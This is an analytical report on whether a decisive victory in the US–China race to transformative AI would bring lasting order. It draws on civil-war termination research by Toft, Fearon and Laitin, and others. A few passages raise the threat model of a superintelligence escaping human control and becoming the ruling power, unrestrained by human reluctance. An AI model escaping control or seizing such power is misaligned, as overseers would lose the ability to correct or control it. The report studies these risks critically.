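# After a decisive win in the race to transformative AI: would dominance bring stable order?

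## What would it mean to win, and what would count as stable order?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes economies and military power about as much as the industrial revolution did. The United States and China, and a few private companies within them, are competing to build more capable systems, and many officials and writers describe this as a race that somebody will win. Some of them also believe that a clear winner could end the contest, that rivals would then have little reason to keep racing or to fight, and that the world would settle into an order the winner could maintain.

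Winning the AI race is official policy in the United States. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In September 2026 he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes as part of the racing narrative it argues against.

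The White House often cites prosperity and national security as benefits of winning the AI race, but not an end to war between states. In the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan*, which the think tank CNAS reprinted with its researchers' comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), the White House predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". On the government's web page for the plan, it adds the hope of turning the American lead into "an enduring global alliance". Vivek Chilukuri, one of the CNAS commentators, saw a tension between proclaiming dominance and asking allies to build on American technology, since foreign governments already worry about depending on it.

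The fuller claim comes from people who write about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) pieces their view together from their statements and calls it the "dominance doctrine". According to the doctrine, once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, progress accelerates and the gap between the leader and everyone else widens, so that even a small lead becomes impossible to close. It also holds that the leader can then use its systems to develop weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, drone swarms and much better missile defence. With these, the leader can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself, or stop their AI programmes by threat alone, and then maintain what the paper calls "an unassailable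 world order". The doctrine assumes that the people who build superintelligence will be able to control it. Those who think they will not, and who expect human extinction or permanent disempowerment instead, hold what the paper calls the "extinction doctrine".

Some holders of the dominance view hope to avoid the disarming strike. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would stay out of their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept limits on building their own. He expected this to produce safety norms and "a semblance of stability". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that democracies could turn their AI superiority into a lasting advantage and perhaps reach an "eternal 1991", a reference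 to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without an equal. Both men hedge, since Aschenbrenner expects only a "semblance" of stability and Amodei presents his outcome as the optimistic case. Amadori and colleagues observe that people with this vision mostly present it as something democracies must attempt, without confidently predicting success.

### Winning a test, a market or the world

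Winning the race can mean quite different things. The smallest win is a lead on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems used to compare AI systems, or on similar measures. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* credits the United States with forty notable models in 2024, against fifteen for China and three for Europe, and with about 75 percent of the world's AI chip cluster performance in May 2025, against 15 percent for China. Those figures are dated, and even current ones would only show who is ahead, because having the best model doesn't oblige others to obey its owner.

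An economic win would be much larger. One country would earn most of the income from AI, and others would depend on its chips, models and standards. This is roughly what the White House describes. Such a win could make the country very rich while every rival kept its army. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if transformative AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. But the research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes the possibility that AI systems able to replace human workers would give their developer an economic lead that it could later convert into stable control.

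The dominance doctrine needs more than either of these. It needs a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage sufficient "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book. In Bostrom's argument, the holder could be a government, a single person or a machine. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage is relative to its time, since a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination can also require much more than the ability to destroy, because a state able to ruin all the others cannot rule them if they can ruin it in return.

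Nuclear weapons set that bar today. A second strike is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack, and a country that has one can inflict unbearable damage on anyone who tries to conquer it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale therefore argues that no advantage is decisive unless it removes the victim's will or ability to retaliate, or makes the retaliation harmless. For example, the leader might destroy every enemy missile and submarine, cut the enemy's leadership off from its forces, or shield its own population.

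Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, similarly distinguish two levels of advantage. At the lower level, an AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure would give its owner sweeping power but leave the victim's nuclear deterrent intact. At the upper level, a "strategic monopoly" would cancel that deterrent and leave rivals at the owner's mercy. Whether any AI lead would reach the upper level is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt it, partly because rivals could catch up by stealing the leader's models.

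Holding such an advantage does not by itself create an order, because the holder may decline to use it. Bostrom distinguishes having the advantage from being willing to use it, while pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder could plausibly bring itself to act. The order that might follow is a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world with one highest decision-making body that nothing inside or outside can overturn. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that this body can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

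The definition leaves open who rules and how. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. Bostrom also includes a moral code that everyone follows because everyone else enforces it. He writes that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral".

### Three tests of an order

"Stable" usually covers several claims at once, and an order can satisfy one of them while failing another.

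Durability is how long the order and the winner's position last. A position can end from outside, when a rival catches up, or from within. Amadori and colleagues doubt that a state that won the race would stay stable internally, because whoever controlled the superintelligence could also seize the government. The most durable outcome is lock-in, in which values or rulers become so entrenched that change is very unlikely for a very long time.

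Peace is the absence of war. It matters here which parties are at peace, since a winner may never fight its main rival while smaller wars continue elsewhere.

Domination is the winner's ability to impose its will on others unchecked, so a mild ruler whom nobody can stop still dominates. An order avoids domination if the losers hold some check on the winner, whether weapons of their own, allies, or votes in a common government. A singleton could therefore avoid it through voting. Bostrom notes that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals, and if the losers of the race were full members of such a republic, the winner would not dominate them.

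The American atomic monopoly shows how the results can diverge. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. pimpale extends the period of clear advantage into the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union also needed the means to deliver its weapons. This supremacy was brief. The two powers did not go to war with each other, though wars went on in Greece, China and Indochina. The United States also did not dominate its rival. It could not dislodge Soviet power from eastern Europe, and its 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy failed. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Stalin saw that American-aligned states could easily outvote the Soviet bloc in the plan's decision-making body, which would have secured American dominance for a generation.

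So the monopoly failed the test of durability but passed the tests on peace between the great powers and on domination. Some American officers urged the United States to press its advantage further with a preventive war. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader argued that early attacks on Soviet cities could have given the United States world domination. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle that now, but it suggests that a monopoly on the most powerful weapon of the day may not give a decisive advantage. That is a reason for caution in inferring such an advantage from a lead in AI.

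The tests can also conflict. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenger. The same tools would leave its subjects with no check on it. Today a badly run state may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, or face reformers who can point to a better example in a neighboring country. Bostrom observes that a bad singleton would lack these correctives. Such an order would do worse on the domination test the longer it lasted.

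### Why promises fail

War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so for almost any war there is some settlement that both would have preferred to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why sensible leaders nevertheless fail to reach it. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side will later be able to break it and cannot prove that it won't. The standard case is a state whose power is growing. It offers to leave its neighbour alone, and may mean it, but in a few years it will be strong enough to take what it wants, and no higher authority can make it keep its promise. The neighbour may then prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance of winning. This can happen even when neither side is foolish, misinformed or especially aggressive.

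An AI race could produce the problem twice, first before anyone has won, when a state that expects to lose may attack to prevent the loss. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over computing that looks harmless, but they think either might take the risk if it became clear that the other's AI development was accelerating explosively.

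After a decisive win, the winner no longer needs to trust the loser, because the loser cannot fight. This is the best reason for expecting such a victory to bring peace. But nobody can then enforce the winner's own promises, such as the non-interference promised in Aschenbrenner's deal. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. If it did, the case for needing a victor would weaken, since rivals could bind themselves before anyone had won.

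### Evidence from civil wars and dominant states

No country has yet won anything like a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world, so the evidence has to come from smaller victories, and civil wars provide the most cases. They are fights over who will govern. Some end in outright victory and others in a negotiated settlement, so researchers can compare how often each kind of ending leads to recurrence, which means the war resumes after it was counted as ended. Committing to a settlement is also hard in civil wars, because a side that disarms may have no means left to enforce it.

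There are fewer dominant states to study, but they are closer in scale to the winner of a race to transformative AI. A world is unipolar when one actor is far stronger than any other, and multipolar when several are of comparable strength. A hegemon is a dominant state that leads and sets rules for others without governing them directly. The history of hegemons is evidence about whether weaker states accept such leadership or balance against it, which means arming or forming alliances to keep the strongest state from dominating.

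The kind of win determines which record is the better guide. Political scientists call a system of states with no authority above them anarchy. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy. Victory in a civil war restores a hierarchy within one country, so it resembles the founding of a singleton. A hegemon, however strong, works within anarchy, and a country that won only the economic contest would be in much the same position.

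Neither comparison is close. A civil war concerns one territory and usually leaves one army. The losers of an AI race would keep their own borders, governments and weapons unless the winner took these away, which would itself require a decisive advantage. A defeated rebel movement has typically had its forces broken, but a state that fell behind in AI might lose without a battle, and could learn of its defeat with its armed forces intact and some time left to use them. So even where researchers find that civil wars seldom recur after one side wins, the finding would not transfer directly to a race between nuclear powers.

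The comparison with past hegemons is weakest where it concerns the winner itself. Past hegemons were states that needed soldiers, taxpayers and allies who could refuse to cooperate. The winner of an AI race might need far fewer willing people, and it might be a company, since, as Segal notes, private laboratories now drive most of the innovation and increasingly rival governments in power. The AI might also act for itself. If superintelligence escaped human control, Rendall and colleagues write, "it might itself become the hierarch". The rulers of past dominant states, like the generals and presidents of 1948, were all reluctant to stake everything they had on an even chance of doubling it. Bostrom argues, as Dialogue Review reports, that much of what has kept humans from exploiting a decisive advantage, including this reluctance, need not restrain a machine.

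## Do civil wars that end in outright victory stay ended?

In *The Causes of Peace* (1993), the political scientist Robert Harrison Wagner argued that a civil war is less likely to resume after an outright victory than after a settlement. When two sides settle, they share a government, and each keeps enough of its organisation to go back to war. When one side wins, it destroys the loser's organisation, which makes restarting the war very difficult. This could hold even if the loser never accepted the result and the winner ruled badly. If Wagner is right, the destruction that keeps the peace also allows the winner to dominate, since the loser has nothing left with which to check it.

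Wagner did not test his argument, but Licklider (1995) tested it on 91 civil wars in *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993*. The results supported Wagner only for wars over identity, in which victories were also more likely than settlements to lead to genocide.

Luttwak (1999), in *Give War a Chance*, turned a similar idea into advice for governments. He argued that outsiders should stop interrupting small wars, because a war resolves a conflict once every side is exhausted or one side has won decisively, and a cease-fire prevents both. In his account, the Arab-Israeli war of 1948–49 might have ended within weeks if two cease-fires ordered by the UN Security Council had not let the armies recover. He saw the same pattern in Croatia and Bosnia, where the combatants used each pause to recruit, train and re-equip. His claim is broader than Wagner's, since exhausted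 enemies might strike a bargain without either having lost, and it rests on a handful of examples.

### Toft's count

*Ending Civil Wars* (Toft 2010) examines the question across a larger set of cases, the 137 civil wars fought between 1940 and 2007 that met six conditions. The fighting had to be about who would govern, involve at least two organised forces, one of them an internationally recognised state, and begin inside such a state's borders. It also had to kill an average of at least 1,000 people per year in battle, and the stronger side had to suffer at least 5 percent of the casualties, which excludes massacres.

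She then sorted the wars by how they ended. In a victory, one side admits defeat and surrenders. In a negotiated settlement neither side admits defeat, and the two agree on how to govern the country afterwards. A cease-fire or stalemate stops the fighting without any such agreement. Toft treats five years without violence as the sign of a stable ending, because that is usually long enough for at least one election. Her measure of recurrence is a simple yes or no: either the war started again or it didn't. For the wars that ended by 2002, her counts are these:

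| How the war ended | Wars | Recurred | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Cease-fire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Victory by either side | 81 | 10 | 12% |
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17% |

The last row is the difference between the two rows above it. Rebels won 33 of the 81 victories, which leaves 48, and two of the ten recurrences followed rebel victories, which leaves eight. The five settlements that failed were in Angola, Iraq, Lebanon, the Philippines and Sudan.

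Toft overstates the difference when she writes that wars ending in victory were "nearly twice as likely to remain settled" as the others. Wars that ended in a negotiated settlement were nearly twice as likely to recur as wars that one side won, but 78 percent of the negotiated settlements lasted, compared with 88 percent of the victories. Most civil wars on her list did not recur, however they ended.

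Raw rates can mislead if the wars differed in other ways. To allow for this, Toft fitted a logit model, which estimates how each feature of a war changes the odds of recurrence:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁·ending + b₂·identity + b₃·territory + b₄·ln(deaths per month) + b₅·ln(total deaths)

Here p is the probability that the war recurs. "Ending" equals 1 if the war ended in the way under study and 0 otherwise. "Identity" equals 1 if the war had ethnic or religious roots, and "territory" equals 1 if the two sides fought over control of a piece of land. She ran the model once for each row of the table, using 116 wars.

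The value of b₁ for victory was −1.935, which means the odds of recurrence were about a seventh of the odds after other endings when the other features were the same. For an average war on Toft's list, victory lowered the probability of recurrence by 24 percentage points, and a negotiated settlement raised it by 27. Rebel victory lowered it by 11 points. Government victory lowered it by about 5, too little to distinguish from no effect. Toft concludes that rebel victories probably account for the advantage of victory in general. A second model that accounts for how long each peace lasted gave similar results.

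The estimated effect of victory is almost twice the raw difference. Of the 36 wars that did not end in victory, nine (25 percent) recurred, a rate only 13 percentage points higher than after victories. Much of the rest of the estimated effect probably comes from the adjustment for intensity. Toft finds that wars with more deaths per month are more likely to recur, and the wars that ended in victory were more intense. They killed about 118,000 people on average over five and a half years, while the settled wars killed about 145,000 over more than fourteen. With this adjustment, the estimated effect of victory in effect includes keeping the peace after wars that would otherwise have been especially likely to recur. That may be correct, but the size of the effect then depends on whether the model adjusts for the right things.

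### Rewards and threats

Toft explains her results by arguing that a lasting peace needs both a reward for keeping it and a credible threat against anyone who breaks it. Negotiated settlements are good at providing rewards, such as elections, offices and money for soldiers who go home. But they usually neglect the army and police, and the foreign powers that could punish a breach seldom have the authority or the will to use force.

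A government that wins a civil war still has its army, so it can threaten anyone who thinks of rebelling again, and it has less need to offer its opponents anything. Victorious rebels also have an army, but they need acceptance at home and from foreign governments, which generally dislike seeing a state overthrown. This gives them a reason to offer benefits as well as make threats, and Toft thinks this is why their victories last longest. She says that a monopoly of force cannot explain the difference between rebel and government victories. Wagner's argument can't explain it either, since the losing organisation is broken in both cases.

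On this account, a settlement could work as well as a victory if it included a real threat. Toft gives the example of El Salvador, where the settlement lasted and, unlike most others, contained detailed provisions for rebuilding the security forces. She recommends more settlements of this kind, with support for one side's victory as the fallback. She rejects Luttwak's advice to let wars burn themselves out.

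Toft's main example of a rebel victory is Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni's National Resistance Army took power in 1986. The new government gave senior posts to leaders of other parties and absorbed soldiers from the armies it had fought. But the Lord's Resistance Army fought an insurgency against that government in the north until shortly before Toft published her article. Recurrence is therefore a seriously limited measure of whether victory brings order, because the war Museveni won can count as ended even though his government spent years fighting another one.

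### How much can the counts establish?

Toft's low recurrence rate for rebel victories depends on how she classified a few wars. Her list has only 33 rebel victories, so three more recurrences would raise the rate from 6 to 15 percent, and four more would raise it to 18 percent, about the same as the rate after government victories. The full list also includes ten colonial wars, but these matter less. Even if all ten were rebel victories that lasted, leaving them out would raise the rate only to 9 percent (two recurrences in 23 wars).

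Other lists include some colonial wars and omit others, so for consistency Toft counted all that met her conditions. That is a reasonable way to build a list, but colonial wars are poor evidence for Wagner's argument because a defeated colonial power kept its own country, government and army. If the war did not return, the reason cannot be that the winner had destroyed the loser's organisation.

Even without any recoding, the counts are small enough for chance to matter a great deal. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the observed one if the way a war ended had no effect on recurrence. Researchers conventionally want this probability, the p-value, to be below 0.05. The values below were calculated for this report from Toft's counts, using the two-sided test.

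| Endings compared | Recurrence rates | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victories and negotiated settlements | 12% and 22% | 0.31 |
| Victories and all other endings | 12% and 25% | 0.11 |
| Rebel victories and negotiated settlements | 6% and 22% | 0.11 |
| Rebel victories and government victories | 6% and 17% | 0.19 |
| Government victories and negotiated settlements | 17% and 22% | 0.74 |

No comparison is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The type of ending may still make a difference, but the counts are too small to distinguish a real difference from chance. If one treats the wars as a sample of what could have happened, the underlying rate of recurrence could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent after rebel victories and from 7 to 44 percent after settlements (95 percent confidence intervals, own arithmetic).

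Victory does have a statistically significant effect in Toft's logit model, because the model also uses information on intensity, identity and other features of each war. Her result for rebel victories is weaker. It passes the 0.05 threshold only with a one-tailed test, which counts evidence only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test on the same estimate gives a p-value of about 0.1 (own arithmetic). When she added national income to the models, the results for rebel victories and for settlements both lost significance, even at the looser threshold of 0.10. She attributes this to missing data, since more than half of the wars had no income figure, and she may be right. But nineteen recurrences are few for estimating the effects of five features.

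Quinn, Mason and Gurses (2007) found that ethnic revolutions and secessionist wars were no more likely to recur than other civil wars, whereas Toft found a large extra risk after identity wars. She attributes the disagreement to the list of wars they used, which Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis compiled and which omits several wars of independence and several failed settlements. The list also treats Afghanistan's fighting as three separate wars. Such choices affect how often wars appear to recur, because splitting one long conflict into three adds two wars and two endings.

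The rate of recurrence also depends on whether one tracks a particular war or a country. Mason (2007), in *Sustaining the Peace After Civil War*, cites a list by Sambanis of 151 civil wars in 75 countries, and 39 of those countries had more than one. That looks far worse than Toft's nineteen recurrences in 117 wars, partly because a country's second war may have new parties and new aims, as in Uganda. Mason reports that whether peace lasts depends on how the war ended, but also on poverty, the political system and the presence of peacekeepers. Several studies he reviews found that peace becomes less likely to fail the longer it has lasted, whatever the country is like, which suggests that getting through the first few years matters most.

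Comparing only victories and settlements leaves out many conflicts. According to IDOS (2015), a German development research institute, the most common outcome of civil strife is a continuing contest in which the two sides use limited force. *How and when armed conflicts end* (Kreutz 2010) introduced data on conflicts from 1946 to 2005 that include small ones and a wider range of endings. Researchers have still not settled how different endings affect the chance of relapse, and *Beyond Victory and Peace*, a conference paper presented in April 2026, returns to the question.

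### Which wars end in victory?

Victories can seem to prevent new wars better than settlements do, even if the way a war ends has no effect on whether it recurs. Suppose that, however they end, wars against weak rebels recur one time in ten and wars between evenly matched sides recur one time in four, and that only wars against weak rebels end in victory. Wars would then recur much less often after victories than after settlements. This is a selection effect, and it arises because endings are not assigned to wars at random.

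IDOS reports that civil wars ending in a peace agreement lasted on average eight times as long as those ending in military victory, and that one-sided victories almost always come within days or months. Toft's figures show a smaller gap in the same direction. By the time the two sides in a long war negotiate, each has usually failed for years to beat the other, so advising them to fight on until one side wins assumes a victory that may not be possible.

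Toft's findings did not change when she added a war's duration, foreign military intervention and the type of government to her models. But the models don't directly measure how strong or popular each side was, and she acknowledges that the qualities that help rebels win may also help them govern. A disciplined movement with wide support is more likely to take power and to keep the peace afterwards, but helping a weaker movement win would not give it that discipline or support.

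Victory ended at least three quarters of the civil wars that finished in each decade from the 1940s to the 1980s, but only 41 percent of those that finished in the 1990s. Two thirds of the negotiated settlements on Toft's list date from the 1990s. She suggests that when the Cold War ended and the superpowers stopped supplying weapons, the fighters in some wars stopped only until they found other money, as in Angola and Sierra Leone. If so, some settlements of the period were signed during a temporary shortage of arms, and their failure is weak evidence about settlements in general. On the other hand, the settlements of the 1990s had less time to fail before the count stopped, so they look better than they might have later.

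Fighting on to victory also kills people before any peace begins. Mason cites averages from the political scientist Caroline Hartzell of about 171,000 battle deaths in civil wars that ended in victory and 87,000 in those that ended in a settlement. Toft's averages are much closer, about 71,000 and 54,000, and chance could easily produce the difference. Relative to population, she finds more deaths in the wars that ended in settlements, which were also much longer. The selection problem applies here too, because nobody knows how many people would have died in the settled wars if the two sides had kept fighting.

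### Why so few civil wars end in compromise

In *Civil war termination*, Fearon and Laitin (2008) explain why civil wars rarely end in compromise. They apply the commitment problem, which Fearon described in a 1995 article on war in general, to power-sharing between a government and rebels. Neither side can credibly promise to share power without trying to seize all of it. Whoever seizes it cannot credibly promise to spare the other, and a loser who is spared cannot credibly promise not to rebel again.

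Their model puts these promises together. In each period the two sides either fight or try to share power. Fighting costs each of them c, and with probability p neither wins, so the war continues into the next period. Power-sharing collapses at once in the simplest version, and one side ends up with everything. It can then pay a cost, k, to eliminate the other permanently. Elimination is worth paying for if k is low enough, because a surviving rival might return to war. The eliminated side suffers a loss of d in every later period, whether through death, prison or some other punishment. When elimination is worthwhile, the two sides will both accept an attempt at power-sharing only if

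2c ≥ pd + k(1 − pδ)

where δ is the weight they give to the next period compared with the present one. The left-hand side is the cost to both of fighting for one more period. The first term on the right is the value of putting off elimination for that period, which happens only if neither side wins. The second term reflects the cost of eliminating the loser after power-sharing collapses, a cost that a winner on the battlefield avoids in the model.

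If elimination is terrible enough, the inequality fails and both sides prefer to keep fighting. Fearon and Laitin describe the willingness to destroy the opponent as "a matter of prudence rather than passion". Each side would be safer if both could promise mercy, but the winner has good reason to fear a loser it has spared.

If eliminating the loser is too difficult, perhaps because the rebels can easily retreat to rough country where they have support, the winner prefers instead to leave the loser in place and keep making concessions to secure its consent. In a related version of the model, power-sharing becomes stable only after the government learns, over years of fighting, that it can't eliminate the rebels. This would help explain why settlements come late, and why the parties are often still able to return to war.

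The record broadly fits the model. Fearon and Laitin examined 70 finished wars in which rebels tried to take over the central government. The government won 40, though it made some concessions in nine of those, and the rebels won 17. Only nine wars ended in power-sharing, and in at least three of these (Cambodia, Laos and Zimbabwe) one side later took full control. Wars that ended in power-sharing had lasted a median of nine years, compared with three for outright government victories and four for rebel victories.

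These figures describe how wars end, so they can't confirm that wars won outright stay ended, but they raise another difficulty with counting recurrences. Researchers usually record Guatemala's war as a negotiated settlement because the UN sponsored talks and the parties signed an agreement. Fearon and Laitin point out that in military terms the government had almost completely crushed the guerrillas, who got very little of what they had fought for. Toft has only 23 settlements, so reclassifying one case like Guatemala as a victory would change the recurrence rate for settlements by about one percentage point, and reclassifying a settlement that failed would change it by about four.

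Fearon and Laitin read accounts of thirty randomly chosen civil wars. In about two thirds of those that had ended, experts thought a change in foreign military support had helped to end the war. For example, the Soviet Union cut its aid to Ethiopia in 1989, and Eritrean rebels defeated the weakened Ethiopian army two years later. Most of these changes in support had little to do with how the war was going. So a decisive victory may depend on a foreign patron's decision, and a new patron could perhaps revive the defeated side.

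### From civil wars to rival states

Fearon and Laitin expect their argument to work differently between states, because a state that loses a war usually keeps its territory and forces. Eliminating that state would be very difficult or impossible, so the two sides can divide land or other goods without leaving either at the other's mercy. They cite an estimate by the political scientist Paul Pillar that about two thirds of wars between states end in negotiation, while about two thirds of civil wars end in victory. Among civil wars, compromise is more common when the rebels want self-rule for a region, since both sides may be able to keep their armies.

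Wagner's reason for trusting victory therefore does not apply to most ways a country could win an AI race, since the losers would keep their armies. Even a serious military defeat might not stop the losers from fighting on. When Tutsi-led rebels took Rwanda's capital in 1994, the defeated Hutu forces regrouped in refugee camps across the border in Zaire and kept fighting. According to Fearon and Laitin, the war ended only after Zaire's president, Mobutu Sese Seko, fell from power and could no longer protect them. A defeated state with its borders intact could regroup on its own territory, without needing a refuge abroad.

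A decisive strategic advantage could remove this difference between civil wars and wars between states. In Fearon and Laitin's terms, it would sharply lower k, the cost of eliminating a rival. The winner could then do to a foreign government what a victorious army can do to rebels, so Wagner's argument would apply and victory might last. But the other half of the argument would apply too. If both countries expected the loser to be at the winner's mercy, each would find it harder to accept a compromise beforehand, for the same reasons that governments and rebels do, and this could make the contest more dangerous.

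We can't learn from the civil-war record how dangerous it would be to let a race between nuclear powers run to outright victory, because none of those wars threatened the world with a nuclear exchange. Luttwak's advice to let wars run their course was meant for wars among lesser powers. He thought American and Soviet efforts to stop such wars had prolonged them, but he still judged those efforts justified during the Cold War because the alternative was a greater risk of nuclear war.

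## What do victors do to the people they defeat?

A civil war can stay ended while the winners kill, expel or silence the people who lost. Toft's earlier working paper, *Peace through Security*, notes that some countries where war never restarts still go through years of corruption, mass abuse of citizens and autocratic rule.

Defeated groups have often suffered much worse than the loss of office. Walter reports in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that most civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended with the "extermination, expulsion, or capitulation" of one side. Toft writes that governments that beat a rebellion have usually exiled or imprisoned the surviving rebels at best, and tortured or murdered them at worst.

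### Killing after victory

Researchers distinguish genocide, which aims to destroy an ethnic, religious or national group, from politicide, which targets people for their political opposition. Harff, in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*, examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, and found that genocide or politicide began during 35 of them (28 percent). Most such killing starts before anyone has won. Hoeffler's survey of statistical studies, *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (2016), reports that the overwhelming majority of mass atrocities happen during civil wars.

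Victory nevertheless seems to raise the risk of killing afterwards. Licklider found this for wars over identity and concluded that it leaves outsiders who want to minimise violence with a dilemma. *Civil War Victory and the Onset of Genocide and Politicide* (Uzonyi, 2015) examined all the periods after civil wars between 1955 and 2009, and found that clear winners were more likely to begin mass killing than governments whose wars had ended in a settlement or without a clear result. Uzonyi's explanation is that a winner can eliminate its opponents without fearing armed resistance. He also argued that winners would choose politicide more often than genocide, because a ruler's political enemies usually belong to several communal groups, and his results supported this.

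Uzonyi expects killing and Wagner expects peace, both because the loser can no longer fight. They could both be right about the same victory. Even if victory raises the risk of mass killing, most victors probably stopped short of it, since about 70 percent of civil wars have ended in victory and only 28 percent of Harff's upheavals led to mass killing at any stage. Mass killing can also follow a settlement. Zimbabwe's war ended with an agreement in 1979, and from 1983 Robert Mugabe's army killed thousands of civilians in the region that supported his main rival.

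The timing of the killing also appears to affect how soon war returns. Gary Uzonyi and Richard Hanania (2017) studied all civil wars between 1946 and 2006 and found that peace lasted longer when the government had carried out mass killing during the war, but fighting returned sooner when the killing began afterwards (summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal*, 2018). They attribute the longer peace to the opposition's reduced ability to fight again. They argue that killing after the war creates new grievances and leaves the government's opponents about as able to fight as before.

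If they are right, some of the wars that count as securely ended may have stayed ended because the government had killed so many of the people who might have resumed them. Their second result is that governments that started killing after their wars seem to have become less safe. This is hard to reconcile with Fearon and Laitin's model, in which a winner makes a one-time effort to eliminate the loser and is then safe. But it is hard to tell whether the killing caused the new wars, because a government may begin killing when it sees its old enemy regrouping, and war might then have come anyway.

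Mass killing can also enrich the group that carries it out. The economist Esteban and two co-authors (2012) count some 50 episodes since the Second World War and model mass killing as a decision about income. A group in power may kill members of another group so that it has fewer people to share with later. The incentive is stronger when a country's income comes from oil or diamonds, and weaker when it comes from people's work, because killing workers means losing what they would have produced.

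### What kind of government follows?

Toft also asked whether countries became more democratic after their wars. She used the Polity score, which runs from −10 for the most authoritarian governments to 10 for the most democratic, and compared each country's score at the start of the war with its score five to twenty years after it ended.

| How the war ended | Average change in Polity score |
|---|---|
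| Negotiated settlement | Up nearly 5 points at first, then down to almost 6 below the starting level after twenty years |
| Cease-fire or stalemate | Little change |
| Government victory | Down 1 to 2 points over the following decades |
| Rebel victory | Up more than 1 point within ten years and more than 2 after twenty |

The improvement after rebel victories was statistically significant at the twenty-year mark, but modest. Countries where rebels won had an average score of −5.11 in the year the war began, so a gain of a little over two points would leave them at about −3, which is still authoritarian. The Belfer Center's *Rethinking Rebellions*, a summary of Toft's article for policymakers, makes the stronger claim that rebel victories "lead to greater stability and democratization".

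The figures can't support such a firm causal claim. Countries that start near the bottom of a scale have more room to rise than to fall, and many countries that had no civil war also became more democratic around 1990. The data end in 2002, so the twenty-year result covers only wars that were over by 1982 and leaves out Uganda, where the rebels won in 1986. The evidence for the steep fall after settlements is weaker still. Toft's working paper lists only eight settlements before 1990, so that figure rests on at most eight cases, none from the 1990s. *Securing the Peace*, a review of her book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, notes that settlements did better than any other ending during the first five years.

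Uganda fits both a hopeful and a bleak reading. Museveni's government set up a council of all adults in every village, and these councils managed local affairs. But the government also kept its ban on other political parties until 2005, and Museveni won a seventh term in January 2026, forty years after he took the capital.

Terrence Lyons (2016), in *The Importance of Winning*, treats Uganda, Ethiopia and Rwanda as examples of how victorious rebels build strong authoritarian parties. Rebels who win a long war have usually governed territory already, and have learned to discipline their members and settle quarrels among their leaders. After victory they turn this organisation into a ruling party, and no rival is strong enough to make them bargain over the rules. Toft and Lyons are partly answering different questions, since she compares the new rulers with the old ones and he asks whether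 the new rulers could ever lose power. Museveni's government in Uganda could be clearly better than those of Idi Amin and Milton Obote and still never let an opponent win.

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way (2022), in *Revolution and Dictatorship*, explain why some victors stay in power for generations. They study movements that seized power by force and then tried to remake society, as in Russia, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Iran. Their argument runs as follows:

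1. The new rulers attack powerful interests at home, such as landowners and churches, and often threaten neighbouring states as well.
2. Those interests fight back, sometimes with foreign help. This reaction can destroy a young regime. The Khmer Rouge, for example, provoked Vietnam into an invasion that drove them from power in Cambodia in 1979.
3. If the regime survives, its leaders have learned to stay together, because a split during the fighting could have killed them all.
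4. The regime also comes out of the struggle with a large army and police force under the command of its own veterans, who are unlikely to stage a coup.
5. During the fighting it destroys the parties, religious bodies and other organisations that might later have led an opposition.

When an economic crisis or mass protest comes decades later, few insiders defect, the army obeys, and the protesters have no strong organisation behind them. In June 1989, the Chinese army obeyed the leadership's order to clear the protesters from Beijing.

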